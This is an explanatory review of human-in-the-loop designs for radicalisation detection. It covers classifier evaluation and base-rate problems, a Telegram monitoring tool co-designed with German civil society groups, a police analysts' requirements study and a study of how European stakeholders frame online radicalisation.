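# Human-in-the-loop designs for radicalisation detection: co-creation, shared decisions and retraining from feedback

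## What radicalisation detectors do and where people can enter the process

Radicalisation detection is the automatic flagging of content, accounts or conversations that appear to show support for, or movement towards, violent extremism. Governments, social media companies and counter-extremism agencies invested in it during the 2010s, when Islamic State (ISIS) and other groups recruited on open platforms such as Twitter and then moved their contacts to encrypted ones. The programs sometimes make serious mistakes. For example, a person wrongly marked as an extremist may come under surveillance or police investigation. These mistakes have led to interest in keeping a human in the loop, which means any arrangement in which people shape, check or correct what an automated system does.

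Fernandez and Alani's 2021 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism*, proposed three ways to involve people in radicalisation detection. Users could help design the tool (co-creation), people and software could decide cases together (shared decisions), and the software could learn from people's corrections (feedback-driven retraining). Each affects a different part of the process that leads a program to flag someone.

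### What the programs look for, and who uses them

Content is the easiest thing to detect. A program classifies each post, image or video on its own. In 2015, for instance, Ashcroft and colleagues trained one to pick out tweets that jihadist groups had released, and concluded that it could support human analysts but never replace them.

Accounts are harder to classify, because the program has to weigh many posts together with profile text and contacts. Berger and Morgan's census of ISIS supporters on Twitter, from the same year, sorted accounts by the words in their profile descriptions. It classified 94% of 1,574 hand-labelled accounts correctly, but only about 70% of accounts had profile information. Most language-processing research in this field aims at one of these two targets, according to *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024), a study of a dataset for detecting radical content.

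A few projects try to predict a person's likely course. Magdy and colleagues tried to predict from the earlier tweets of 57,000 Twitter users who had mentioned ISIS which of them would support the group and which would oppose it. Prediction of this kind has a poor reputation. The Australian National University's *Can science predict who's at risk of radicalising to violent extremism?* attributes this to the rarity of attacks and to the concept of radicalisation itself, which security practitioners introduced after 9/11 and researchers had to define afterwards. The article also questions whether the pessimism is justified.

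Platforms are the largest users. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) notes that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all run automated detection and moderation for hate speech, a neighbouring category. Police and intelligence analysts want a ranking of people so they know whom to look at first. Other users include civil society organisations (CSOs), which are non-profit groups that monitor extremists or advise their targets, and prevention workers more broadly. GNET's *Harnessing AI for Online P/CVE Efforts* (2025) covers how prevention workers use AI to analyse, detect and disrupt extremist activity. The consequences of a false alarm differ between users, since a platform deletes a harmless post while a police force may open a file on a harmless person.

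### From collection to action

Radicalisation detection involves five steps: collection, labelling, training, scoring and action. Lane, State-Davey and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural Analytics*, describe a system from the British defence company QinetiQ that covers all five. They first presented it at a conference in 2021, so it predates the current generation of language models, but the steps have not changed much. The system is designed to detect radicalisation by following what people say over time, and to help analysts decide whom to investigate.

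The team first gathered 840 English quotations from Wikiquote, a public collection of sayings by notable people. The speakers were Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, Islamic anti-violence campaigners, and British and European politicians. The politicians stood in for the general public. The team included the campaigners so that the program would not learn to treat any talk of Islam as a warning sign.

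Annotators, the people who label examples from which a model learns or on which it is tested, then marked each quotation as centrist, extremist or terrorist. This step is easy to underrate. For a companion set in Arabic, a single rater went through 1,005 quotations, found nothing extremist among those from the Iraqi parliament, and on that basis the team labelled all 1,995 parliamentary quotations centrist. That is probably right. It is also an assumption about most of the set, and the model learned it as fact. (Annotators also disagree with one another, often for good reasons.)

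For training, an encoder turned each quotation into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, the support vector machine, then found the boundary that best separated the labelled groups. The result was a classifier, a program that sorts new items into categories learned from labelled examples.

Scoring applies the classifier to material nobody has labelled. Most classifiers return a score, and somebody must choose a threshold, the score or level of risk above which a system or reviewer acts. A lower threshold flags more extremists and more innocent people. The QinetiQ system also has a tracker, which treats each statement as a noisy measurement of the speaker's state of mind and estimates where that state is heading. In the 2023 version, a much larger share of a person's later statements must be harmless before the tracker lowers their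 rating. Lane and colleagues made this change because terrorists often say ordinary things, but it would also make the system slow to clear an innocent person it had misrated.

Action is the step that follows detection. An analyst may look at the results on a display and decide whether to investigate, or a platform may remove a post without human review.

### What 97% means

Research in this field often uses three measures. False positives are innocent items or people flagged as extremist. Recall is the share of extremist items that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually extremist. A detector can have high recall but very low precision, and publications tend to present the better figure first.

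The QinetiQ classifier detected 97% of the terrorist quotations in English and 81% of the extremist ones. These recall figures show that the words of known terrorists and extremists differ enough from those of politicians and campaigners for a fairly simple program to tell them apart. But the English set held only 28 terrorist quotations, so one more miss would have lowered the 97% figure by between three and four percentage points.

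The testing method also favoured the program. Lane and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the program trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, until every quotation has been tested once. They describe dividing the data by quotation, not by speaker, so the program may have trained on other quotations from the same people it was tested on. When they ran some of their experiments with a single split into training and test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) fell by 4% to 10%, which they attributed to the smaller training sets. A model fitted to Wikiquote remarks about Brexit did worse, and could no longer tell the camps apart when applied to House of Commons speeches on the same subject. They concluded that a model needs training data that suit its intended use, and quotations from famous people are very different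 from the posts of an unknown nineteen-year-old.

Precision can be low even when balanced accuracy is high. Of the 2,314 Arabic quotations, 21 were terrorist, and the detector's balanced accuracy was 93%. If its error rate was the same for terrorist and other quotations, it would catch 19 or 20 of the terrorist ones and wrongly flag about 160 others. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, even though the researchers had deliberately included terrorists in the collection.

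The tracker takes its probabilities from the mix of speakers in its dataset. It puts the chance that a speaker is a terrorist at 14.6%, and it treats anyone who makes a terrorist statement as certain to be a terrorist, because only terrorists in the data had made such statements. Neither figure could hold for a general population, which includes people who joke, quote, boast and rant. The team's evidence on whether words predict deeds comes from British MPs, whose speeches on Brexit correlated with their votes, though party membership influenced the votes more.

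### One million accounts

The base rate is the share of screened items that are truly extremist. It affects precision more than almost any change an engineer can make to the classifier. For example, suppose a police force screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are of real concern. The detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
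| Of real concern | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged people are innocent. In general, where the false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

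In a population where one account in ten is of real concern, roughly the proportion in a research dataset, the same detector flags 95,000 accounts correctly and 9,000 wrongly, and its precision rises to 91%. A precision figure from a laboratory is therefore little guide to performance in deployment unless the base rate is reported with it.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not a useful measure either, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99% for the detector in the example.

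For even half of the flags to be correct at the original base rate, with recall unchanged, a better classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,500, compared with one in 100 now. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more of the 100 accounts the detector is meant to find. Munk (2017) describes the same problem in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, a review of the literature on programs sold to predict terrorist attacks. The alternative is to have people read the 10,094 flagged accounts to find the 95 that were flagged correctly, and the results then depend on how well those readers judge.

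Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, found a low base rate of extremist speech in text used to train language models. This is content detection, which is close in subject to radicalisation detection but assesses documents rather than account holders. They drew 200,000 documents at random from Dolma, an open training corpus, had four language models flag the extremist ones, and had another model recheck the flags. Under the British government's definition of extremism, the four models each flagged between 195 and 587 documents, and the recheck confirmed between 150 and 225 of each model's flags, or roughly one document in a thousand.

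Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the surviving texts and judged 10 of them extremist. Of the other 20, six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, four were news articles, and most of the rest were violent or partisan texts or discussions whose context she could not establish. The results varied with the definition in the models' instructions. She judged five of the ten texts found with the British definition extremist, compared with three and two for definitions by the terrorism scholars Alex Schmid and J.M. Berger. With one reader and ten texts per definition, the sample is too small to rank the definitions. The findings are still a reason for caution about agreement between models, because two models had already agreed on all 30 texts.

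Nikolaev and Mattheis could not measure recall, because someone would have had to read the discarded documents, nearly all of them innocent, to find what the models had missed. They therefore present their count as a lower bound. Anyone who runs a detector on rare material has the same difficulty, because reviewers who read only the flagged documents can find false positives but not misses.

### What Fernandez and Alani proposed

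The chapter is the fifth in McDaniel and Pease's *Predictive Policing and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but its text is somewhat older, with online references last checked in October 2019. It surveys AI work on online extremism, mainly jihadist and mainly on Twitter, and is critical of it.

The field had no agreed definition of radical content or of a radical account. Governments pressed companies to remove such material without defining it, so the companies had to decide what counted. Researchers often trained detectors on labels that nobody had verified. In 2016, Rowe and Saif counted accounts as pro-ISIS if they used certain vocabulary or shared material from known pro-ISIS accounts. A year later, Saif and colleagues used 566 of those accounts as the positive examples for a new classifier. If the first rule caught journalists or devout Muslims, the new classifier learned to catch them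 too, and its test could not reveal the error because the test accounts came from the same source. The people who did check labels were often students or crowdworkers who lacked the religious or political knowledge to judge them. Fernandez and Alani warn of false positives such as the news headline "Islamic State hacks Swedish radio station".

The data also covered short periods, often a few months. A classifier trained on such data may learn to treat a town's name as a sign of extremism because ISIS held the town when the data was collected. Once ISIS loses the town, the name may become a sign of non-extremist content. This is an example of concept drift, in which the language or behaviour a model was trained to recognise changes over time and its training data becomes out of date.

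The comparison groups were poor as well. Many studies compared extremists with random Twitter users, who are easy to tell apart from extremists because they talk about things like work and pets, so success at this is of little use. A useful detector has to distinguish ISIS supporters from reporters, counter-extremism campaigners and religious people who use the same words. This is harder, and few datasets contained verified examples of these other groups.

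Meanwhile, extremists adapted by altering words, pixelating images, posting through front organisations, returning under new names after a ban, and moving to Telegram or to decentralised services where no company could delete their files.

Later papers describe much the same problems. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) repeats the complaints about definitions, dated data and false positives, but it cites the chapter for several of them, so it adds agreement more than evidence. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded language, still found that datasets covered a limited range of ideologies and languages, and that annotation was hard because there was no settled definition.

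Fernandez and Alani list six directions for future research. One is "better integration of humans and technology", under which they set out the three proposals in four sentences.

- "Co-creation with users" would gather different points of view, so that developers attack the problem from several angles at once. The chapter does not say who the users are. Analysts, moderators and the communities most exposed to false positives would ask for different tools.
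- "Technology and humans deciding together" would bring human expertise into the decision, to soften the effect of "erroneous or controversial outputs". These are contested outputs: flags or labels that competent people, or the person flagged, dispute.
- "Human feedback for technology adaptation" would collect people's corrections and retrain the algorithm on them, so that it keeps up with new behaviour, themes and strategies.

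Co-creation begins before the collection step of the five-step process, with the choice of what to look for. Shared decisions come between scoring and action, and retraining feeds the results of action back into training. The proposals address real weaknesses, but Fernandez and Alani offered them as research directions, using words such as "could" and "can help", and tested none of them.

A fair test of co-creation compares the co-created tool with one that developers built for the same task without users' involvement, and has the same kind of people try both on the same material. Praise from the partners who took part is weaker evidence because they have a stake in the result. If there is no comparison tool, evaluators can at least check which features exist only because a user asked for them, and whether those features reduced errors.

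Shared decisions improve accuracy only if the program and reviewer together do better than either does alone. Suppose the program alone judges 85 posts in 100 correctly, the reviewer alone 75, and the two together 80. The reviewer does better with the program's help, but the organisation would make fewer mistakes by using the program alone, though there may be legal or moral reasons to keep the reviewer. Researchers must therefore report all three figures at a realistic base rate, or at least count false positives and misses separately.

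To evaluate retraining, researchers should compare the model before and after on material that neither version has seen and that people posted after the corrections were made. Success on the corrected items shows only that the model can memorise. The test should also include older material, in case learning this year's slogans has made the model worse at recognising last year's. Any new labels might improve the model, so the most informative comparison is between a model retrained on the corrections and one retrained on an equal number of ordinary new labels.

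## A Telegram monitoring tool designed with German civil society groups

Fernandez and Alani recommended designing detectors with their users but did not say who the users were. CSO staff who monitor the far right online are good candidates because they know the material well, but research on software for this kind of work has mostly concentrated on content moderators and fact-checkers. In *Ctrl-F-Resist*, Steffen and Mihaljević (2026) interviewed these staff in Germany and involved them in designing a tool for monitoring Telegram, a messaging app with public channels that far-right groups use heavily. Both researchers work at the Hochschule für Technik und Wirtschaft, a university of applied sciences in Berlin, and had previously worked on classifiers for harmful content.

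The tool's users and material are similar to those in radicalisation detection. Eight of the 15 participants worked for organisations that focus on the far right, and some advised people whom extremists had threatened. But the tool does not rate whether anyone is moving towards violent extremism. Its only classifier is designed to detect conspiracy theories in single messages, and a person can believe a conspiracy theory without supporting violence.

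### Interviews and workshops

Steffen and Mihaljević held 13 interviews with 15 practitioners from 12 organisations between October 2024 and January 2025. They found the first participants through a partner CSO and other contacts, and those participants recommended others. Seven of the 15 mainly did monitoring and five mainly gave advice, while the rest kept archives, analysed material or developed software. Only three had a technical education. The interviews were held by video call and lasted 30 minutes to an hour.

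The interviewers asked how participants worked, what made the work difficult and where AI could help. Some participants did not know what software could do, so the interviewers sometimes gave examples, such as network analysis or automatic video summaries. Steffen and Mihaljević acknowledge that this led participants to consider features they might not have raised themselves. The participants' accounts of their current work are therefore stronger evidence than their wishes for particular features.

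The researchers then used thematic analysis, which involves attaching a short descriptive code to each relevant passage and grouping the codes into themes. Both of them coded the same two interviews separately, with very similar results, and Steffen coded the rest alone. Her first map had 714 codes in 25 themes, and several rounds of joint revision reduced it to 329 codes in 21 themes. Thematic analysis is better at finding the range of views in a group than at showing how common each view is, and Steffen and Mihaljević mostly write that "most", "many" or "some" participants held an opinion without giving numbers.

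Two one-day workshops with interviewees followed. Beforehand, participants could name Telegram channels relevant to their work, which the team loaded into an early version of the tool. At the workshops, they created accounts, tried the search functions, read automatic transcripts of audio messages and looked at the "conspiracy score" the classifier had given each message. Using channels they had chosen made the exercise more realistic than a demonstration on prepared data, because participants already knew some of what the tool should find.

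### How monitors work now

Most monitoring is manual. Participants follow channels in the ordinary Telegram app and repeat the same searches. When they find something important, they take a screenshot and perhaps write a note. One participant said a long comment thread could end up as a hundred images. Some export whole channels with Telegram's desktop program, but few organisations have a database, and only two participants mentioned having their own scripts for collecting posts.

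Audio and video take the most time to monitor. A livestream from a demonstration can show who was there and what they said, but monitors can't search it for keywords, so they have to watch all of it. Livestreams and stories also disappear quickly, and some participants suspected that extremists chose these formats because they are hard to archive.

Screenshots serve as evidence when a post may be criminal. Only one participant mentioned that someone might accuse their organisation of altering the screenshots. That organisation computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file, and saves a copy with an independent web archive.

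CSOs need to keep evidence in case someone they have written about sues them, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits the personal data they may store. One participant said CSOs are "like journalists, but are not journalists". They rarely benefit from the legal exemptions that university researchers have. Some organisations have reduced or stopped their monitoring because of these rules. Others monitor only public channels, so they miss threats and plans discussed in closed groups.

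Participants said that far-right activists were also ready to sue and had called for people to flood monitoring projects with GDPR requests, each of which takes staff time to answer. Participants also reported attacks on their organisations, and some monitored from throwaway accounts that they could abandon if identified. A few worried that a future government might treat their archives as illegal "enemy lists".

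Most CSOs depend on short-term grants, so they struggle to pay for technical staff or years of tool maintenance. Commercial services cost money too, and participants complained that some focus on Facebook and on cases that are easy to prosecute. Data has also become harder to access, because Meta and X have closed the interfaces that let outside programs collect posts or raised the price of using them.

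Several of these problems also make it harder to train a detector. CSOs cannot easily pool the material they have collected, because copyright and data protection law restrict sharing and trained staff have to anonymise documents by hand first. One participant added that organisations which train their own classifier tend to keep it to themselves because it took so much effort. The people best able to label far-right material therefore have difficulty turning their knowledge into shared training data.

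### What they wanted, and why many distrusted classifiers

Most participants' top priority was better search. They wanted to search all of Telegram, not only the channels they already followed. They also wanted searches that run around the clock and send an alert when, for instance, a channel mentions a person or organisation that might become a target. People monitoring Telegram sometimes don't know the right search term, so participants suggested a search for similar posts and better ways to discover new local channels. Almost all of them wanted automatic transcripts of audio and video.

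With search, the monitor decides what a post means. The tool returns material that matches a query, and the monitor can change the query if the results are poor. A classifier applies a category that somebody defined in advance, and the monitor sees only the result. This difference matters because the field has no agreed definitions, and one organisation may define antisemitism or a threat differently from another.

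Participants distrusted automatic classification for several reasons, the first being that classifiers make mistakes. One adviser feared a "watered-down picture" of what was happening. People who assess threats were particularly worried about recall, since a missed threat may lead to an attack on someone they are supposed to protect.

They also doubted that a program could understand coded language. Antisemitic posts often rely on hints that readers in the scene will recognise. Participants found existing models weak on German-language material. A general hate speech classifier may have been trained on English examples or a platform's rules, which would help little with the slang of a neo-fascist youth group in rural Germany.

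Participants were also concerned about credibility, because a CSO's influence depends on whether journalists, clients and courts believe it. One thought people would believe the staff more readily than a program. Another pointed out that if a classifier had contributed to a case, somebody would have to explain the model in court. A monitor who has read a post can explain why it amounts to incitement, but it is much harder to explain why a neural network gave the same post a score of 0.87, even when the score is right.

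Despite these objections, participants welcomed the use of AI for transcription, even though speech recognition also makes mistakes, especially with names. A monitor can check a doubtful transcript against the recording in seconds, so an error there does less damage than a wrong label that an organisation repeats in public. A lack of technical knowledge did not explain all the distrust, because two of the three participants with a technical education also raised problems with classifiers.

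The third participant wanted a classifier for triage (sorting cases by urgency) and suggested separating unclear posts from plainly threatening or criminal ones, so that staff could read the most serious first. Others also saw some value in automatic pre-sorting, including the adviser who feared a watered-down picture but also said automation would help "really massively". Some wanted several classifiers for different kinds of discrimination, or a program that would pick out calls to action and images advertising a demonstration.

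Someone might distrust a classifier's labels and still want its ranking. Suppose that 10,000 new posts appear in a day, 20 of them contain serious threats, and an adviser has time to read 500. An adviser who picked posts at random would find one threat on average. If a classifier places 16 of the 20 threats among its 500 highest-ranked posts, the adviser can find 16 by reading those. Only about 3% of these posts are threats, so the labels would be useless as accusations, but the ranking still saves a great deal of reading. The other four threats are among the 9,500 posts that nobody reads. An organisation that relied on such a ranking would need to read a random sample of the low-ranked posts from time to time to estimate how many threats it was missing.

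### The prototype's eight components

Steffen and Mihaljević used the interviews to define a workflow that runs from collecting data to searching it and writing reports. With the partner CSO, they then added eight components to the prototype. Each addresses a need that participants had described, though several do so only in part.

| Component | Need it answers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
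| Collection of past and new messages, with a choice of period and attachment types | Saving posts before their authors delete them | Platforms other than Telegram |
| Transcription of audio messages | Finding a passage without hearing the whole recording | Reliable recognition of names |
| Search by keyword and by meaning, in text and images | Better search, including when the exact words are unknown | A search of all Telegram, beyond the messages collected |
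| Channel recommendation | Discovering new channels | An alternative to Telegram's own suggestions, which participants found limited and repetitive |
| Classifier for conspiracy theories | Pre-sorting large volumes of posts | Classifiers for threats, calls to action and discrimination |
| Dashboard with saved searches, post statistics and tags | Replacing scattered screenshots and notes, and working together | Export functions, which workshop participants requested |
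| Settings for data retention, models, hardware and storage | Meeting different legal duties and budgets | Settings that people without technical training can easily change |
| Separate software modules that an organisation can install itself | Keeping sensitive data away from outside companies | Installation without technical help |

The search component comes closest to what participants asked for. Its keyword search finds exact terms. Its semantic search turns a query into a list of numbers, as the encoder in the QinetiQ system did with quotations, and returns the messages whose lists are most similar. This lets a monitor find a post that makes the same point in other words. A second model does this for text and images together, so a monitor can search for a picture by describing it.

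The prototype transcribes audio with Whisper, an open-source speech recognition program that an organisation can run on its own computers. Some participants already used Whisper but had to download each audio file and process it with their own scripts. The main improvement for transcription is convenience, which may determine whether an organisation with few technical staff searches the recordings at all.

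The conspiracy theory classifier in *Civil Society in the Loop* (Pustet, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) is a less obvious response to the interviews, which gave stronger reasons to detect threats. The team probably chose conspiracy theories because it already had a model for them, which three of its members had published in 2024. The classifier attaches a yes-or-no label and a confidence score to each post in the search results. Monitors can mark labels as wrong, and the team hopes to use these corrections to improve the model. It is small enough to run without an expensive graphics card, which suits the users' budgets.

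The design gives the classifier a modest role. Pustet and colleagues call its output "only one of several features", and people monitoring Telegram can search and tag posts without relying on the label. The team publishes the software as Teledash on its public code page, ARAI-Telegram. The AI-powered features are in a separate repository and are described there as optional, so an organisation that distrusts them or lacks the hardware can leave them out.

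The last two components show a conflict between what participants wanted and what they could manage. Participants asked for open-source software on their own machines because they did not trust outside services with sensitive data and could not afford large fees. But someone has to install the software, edit a configuration file and keep a server running. Twelve of the 15 participants had no technical education, so many organisations would probably need help from specialists they cannot afford.

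### What the workshops exposed

Workshop participants spent much of their time searching for topics from their own work. They particularly valued saved searches and tags for keeping and organising what they found. Several asked for export functions so they could analyse results in other programs or put them in a report. In the earlier interviews, one participant had wanted to flag posts and have the tool produce a report at the end.

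The server also reached its limits when several people used the tool at once. This is a serious fault in software meant for shared use, and interviews were unlikely to reveal it. A more powerful server would help, but a CSO with little money may not be able to pay for one, so the developers also have to make the software more efficient.

Data protection came up repeatedly. Participants compared how their organisations tried to stay within the law, and discussed investigation methods and possible cooperation. The workshops also gave people who do similar work in separate, often secretive organisations a day to learn from one another, a benefit that had little to do with the software.

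Steffen and Mihaljević do not report what participants thought of the conspiracy scores, so the workshops add little to what the interviews revealed about classification. The study also does not show whether participants became more or less sceptical after seeing a classifier work on their own material. Participants could have compared the scores with their own judgements of channels they knew well, and even a rough count of disagreements would have been informative.

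### The manual labor trap

Steffen and Mihaljević describe a "manual labor trap", in which a shortage of tools can perpetuate itself. A CSO without suitable software monitors by hand, using whatever free programs its staff can combine. This takes up the time and money that the organisation would need to build or learn something better. As the far right publishes more material on more platforms, the organisation covers a smaller share of it. Its staff also spend longer looking at violent and hateful content, which may harm their mental health.

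The causes are mainly financial and legal. A one- or two-year grant may pay for the first version of a tool but not for the repairs it needs when Telegram changes something. Pustet and colleagues mention an open-source monitoring system from 2017 that has some similar functions but is no longer maintained. Competition for the same limited funds makes things worse because it gives CSOs a reason to stress how they differ from one another. Some larger German organisations have built their own monitoring tools but generally do not share them.

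Steffen and Mihaljević conclude that a small CSO is unlikely to escape the trap alone. They favour shared software and technical staff, paid for by long-term public funding, and want researchers to study how such cooperation succeeds or fails. They also warn that somebody has to control the shared system, and that a large organisation may contribute more and end up deciding what the others can do with it.

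The explanation is plausible and fits what participants said about their work, but it is a hypothesis about change over time, drawn from interviews that took place within four months. To test it, researchers would have to follow several organisations for some years and see whether those that received lasting technical support stopped working by hand. Those organisations might instead monitor more channels with the same amount of manual work.

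The trap affects how one should judge co-creation. If CSOs lack time above all, then interviews, workshops and corrections to a classifier all use up what the tool is meant to save. The researchers did not pay participants, although most took part during working hours and wanted a say in the software. A design process that takes more than a few hours of conversation and a day of testing would probably lose the smallest organisations first.

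### How strong the case for co-creation is

The interviews seem to have changed the researchers' priorities. They had started the project as builders of classifiers, but they ended up recommending that other researchers put speech recognition and name extraction ahead of new classifiers. Only one of the prototype's eight components classifies posts. If the team had consulted only the research literature on hate speech, it might well have worked on a more accurate model instead, which would not have let the participants search livestreams.

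It is harder to say which components exist only because users asked for them, because the team developed the prototype during the interviews and Steffen and Mihaljević do not set out what they had planned beforehand. An earlier project, the Prototype Fund's *Teledash*, ran from September 2021 to February 2022 and already aimed to collect and evaluate public content on Telegram. Grischa Stanjek was on its team and later co-wrote *Civil Society in the Loop* as a member of democ, a German CSO. The shared name and team member suggest that the present tool grew out of the earlier one, in which case the choice of Telegram came before the interviews.

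The choice of Telegram matters because full co-creation begins with choosing the problem. One participant said that Telegram was still relevant but that less was happening there in public than before, and another thought Instagram and TikTok were particularly important for far-right content aimed at young people. The interviewers asked about other platforms, but the project was about Telegram, and the answers could not easily change that. However, democ is itself a civil society group, so at least one organisation of the kind the tool was meant for may have helped choose the platform. The other CSOs then influenced the features.

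The study did not compare Teledash with another tool, so it cannot show that Teledash is better than software designed without these users. Researchers could make that comparison by having the same monitors search the same channels with Teledash, the ordinary Telegram app and an existing research toolkit such as 4CAT, which Steffen and Mihaljević group with tools developed with little systematic input from practitioners. They could then count the relevant posts each person found in an hour and check a sample of the remaining posts for any that were missed.

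The study also does not measure detection quality. It gives no recall or precision for the classifier on the participants' channels and no figures for the search function, which can also miss relevant posts. The workshops were an early part of the design process, and the researchers do not present them as a final evaluation. The participants' praise for the saved searches and tags is encouraging, but they had helped to shape the tool and had used it for a day.

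Participants also knew that the researchers built tools for detecting hateful content, which may have affected their answers. Steffen and Mihaljević reply that participants often criticised such tools, which suggests that they were not simply telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. This reply is reasonable, since politeness would have led participants to praise classifiers, and their real distrust may be even greater than the interviews indicate. But the interviewers asked questions about AI, which could have made classification a bigger topic in the interviews than it is in the participants' daily work. Participants also had their own reasons to value human expertise highly, since their organisations offer expertise.

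The findings may not apply far beyond this group, because all the organisations work in Germany, where a CSO can hope to use its evidence in court. Steffen and Mihaljević point out that monitors in an authoritarian state might care more about anonymity than about evidence for a trial. The people whose posts the tool collects had no part in the design. There are good reasons not to invite far-right activists to a workshop, but public channels also have members who argue with the extremists or are merely curious, and a false positive would affect them too.

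When Steffen and Mihaljević completed the paper, they were still running a longer test with two civil society projects to find out how the tool fits into everyday monitoring. They report no results from it. The test could show whether monitors still use the tool after several months, whether an organisation without a developer can keep it running, and whether anybody pays attention to the conspiracy score. It cannot settle whether co-creation produces better detectors, because it covers only two projects.

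## Police analysts, local stakeholders and NGOs as co-designers

The German monitors who helped shape Teledash advise people targeted by extremists and write about the far right. Police investigators, clergy and fact-checkers have different jobs and would probably ask for different tools. Three European projects consulted people in these roles. A British team interviewed investigators about a system for tackling a crime it is not allowed to name. A Dutch-led team asked police, clergy, activists and academics what online radicalisation is, but built no software. The EU-funded project HATEDEMICS developed a platform for answering hate speech and disinformation, which are related problems. None of this work tested radicalisation detection itself, although the Dutch-led study is directly about radicalisation.

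### A police tool for an undisclosed crime

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, describe a system that flags criminal behaviour in large volumes of incoming data. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from naming the crime or explaining how the models work, but they say that the material can be distressing and that the system should reduce how much of it investigators have to process by hand. The crime may not be extremism, so the study is relevant here mainly because of its users.

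The research was part of a five-year collaboration between a British law enforcement agency and four universities. A senior manager chose three teams that investigate the crime and invited their members to take part. Twelve investigators gave eleven interviews, each lasting up to an hour and a half, and another participant sent an anonymous written response. The interviewers could take notes but not record anyone, so the remarks in the paper are summaries, some with words removed, and not the investigators' exact words.

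Two researchers, a software engineer and a forensic psychologist, separately extracted every requirement they found in the notes. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.42 to 0.52 for the first three interviews and 0.62 to 0.86 for the rest. They ended up with 827 separate requirements.

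That total excludes requests outside the system's predefined functions, which the team discarded for lack of time. The investigators could influence how the tool behaved, and they helped define the categories that the models predict, so their influence went beyond screen layout. But this was not full co-creation, because the project's purpose was already fixed.

### What the investigators asked for

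The investigators said they had an endless supply of data and too little time to read it. One said that an earlier tool identified the right things but also produced many false positives, and that they had yet to see an automated tool as effective as manual work.

The interviewees wanted a fast system, but accuracy came first. One investigator defined accuracy as understanding context "like a human can", a more demanding standard than a good score on a test set. They also wanted a short report with each result, explaining why the tool had flagged something and which parts to review. A confidence score could accompany the report, as a number or in the standard phrases of British intelligence assessment, which run from "remote chance" to "almost certain". One investigator wanted the tool to mark doubtful results as doubtful. The tool also had to adapt, for instance if the government lost interest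 in an activity. When the interviewers asked which quality mattered most, the answer in two sets of notes was ease of use.

In the resulting design, data protection officers approve the data, and the models process it while investigators do other work. Each prediction comes with an explanation. Investigators assess input that the models handle badly, validate the output, update the categories and make the final decision. A data scientist periodically checks the system's performance.

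The team trained several models for the same category so that the system would not miss a crime, but this could increase false positives. Suppose three models each catch 80% of the true cases and wrongly flag 1% of innocent items, and a flag from any one of them sends the item to an investigator. If their errors are independent, the system catches about 99% of the true cases but also flags about 3% of innocent items. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice. Nowack and colleagues give no error rates and do not explain how the system combines the models, so we cannot tell whether the investigator who complained about false positives would be better off.

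### Feedback and the case against full automation

Some investigators were willing to help improve the tool. One would gladly take the time to explain why they had changed a result, and another was happy to give feedback for its future use. This is encouraging for feedback-driven retraining, but finding time during a busy week is harder than promising it in an interview. Nowack and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, in which people who gave feedback to a system trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed.

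Nowack and colleagues think such a system is very unlikely ever to be fully automated. Offenders change their methods, governments change their guidance and new kinds of information appear in the data, so someone has to notice when the categories no longer fit. Investigators also said some cases require human intuition. The paper contrasts this with software repair, where some developers will accept automatic fixes without checking them if the tool has a good record and a mistake would do little damage.

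The argument from change supports regular updates more than human review of every flag. Investigators could revise the categories once a year and leave individual cases to the program in between. One participant was happy for the tool to run continuously with a check "maybe every month or year", but would not pass on its output without being certain of it. The views of a dozen investigators about intuition are weak evidence of what future models will be able to do, especially since the question concerns their own jobs. Accountability is a stronger reason to keep people involved. If the police act on a flag, somebody has to answer for the decision, and in this design that person is the investigator.

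### Four ways of framing online radicalisation

Police investigators know the crimes they handle well, but radicalisation has no settled definition, and a detector has to apply one. *Grounds for Cooperation in the Radicalisation Governance Milieu* (van Oorschot, Touburg and colleagues, 2024) reports on 66 interviews across seven European countries about how people understood the term. The participants were 25 people in law enforcement (three in the private sector), 16 religious or community leaders, 15 policy advisers or activists, and 10 academic and other experts. The interviewers also asked them to react to fictional scenarios in which police used algorithms to investigate online radicalisation.

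Van Oorschot and her team looked for issue frames, which are ways of organising what one knows about a problem. A person's frame affects what they regard as the cause and whom they expect to act. The team found four frames that police and community leaders largely shared. Earlier researchers had assumed that police saw radicalisation as a security threat and that community leaders resisted this view.

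Participants attributed radicalisation to personal causes, such as trauma or poor critical thinking, and to social ones, such as unemployment and discrimination. Many combined the two, saying that social conditions help to produce even a "lone wolf". A program that analyses one person's posts can detect signs of personal distress but provides little information about the local job market.

Another frame treats radicalisation as a concept whose meaning changes with national and political context. Bulgarian participants talked about football crowds. Most of the German police officers rejected Islam as an explanation for Islamist radicalisation and pointed to deprivation and anti-Muslim discrimination. Some participants thought majorities use the word "radical" to silence minorities who ask for their rights.

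In the "delicate balance" frame, the state has a duty to protect people but can easily go too far. A Dutch rabbi was reluctant to support large-scale surveillance of particular groups even when they threatened his synagogue. He recalled that the German occupiers had used detailed population records to find Jews. He worried about function creep, in which an authority collects information for one purpose and later uses it for another.

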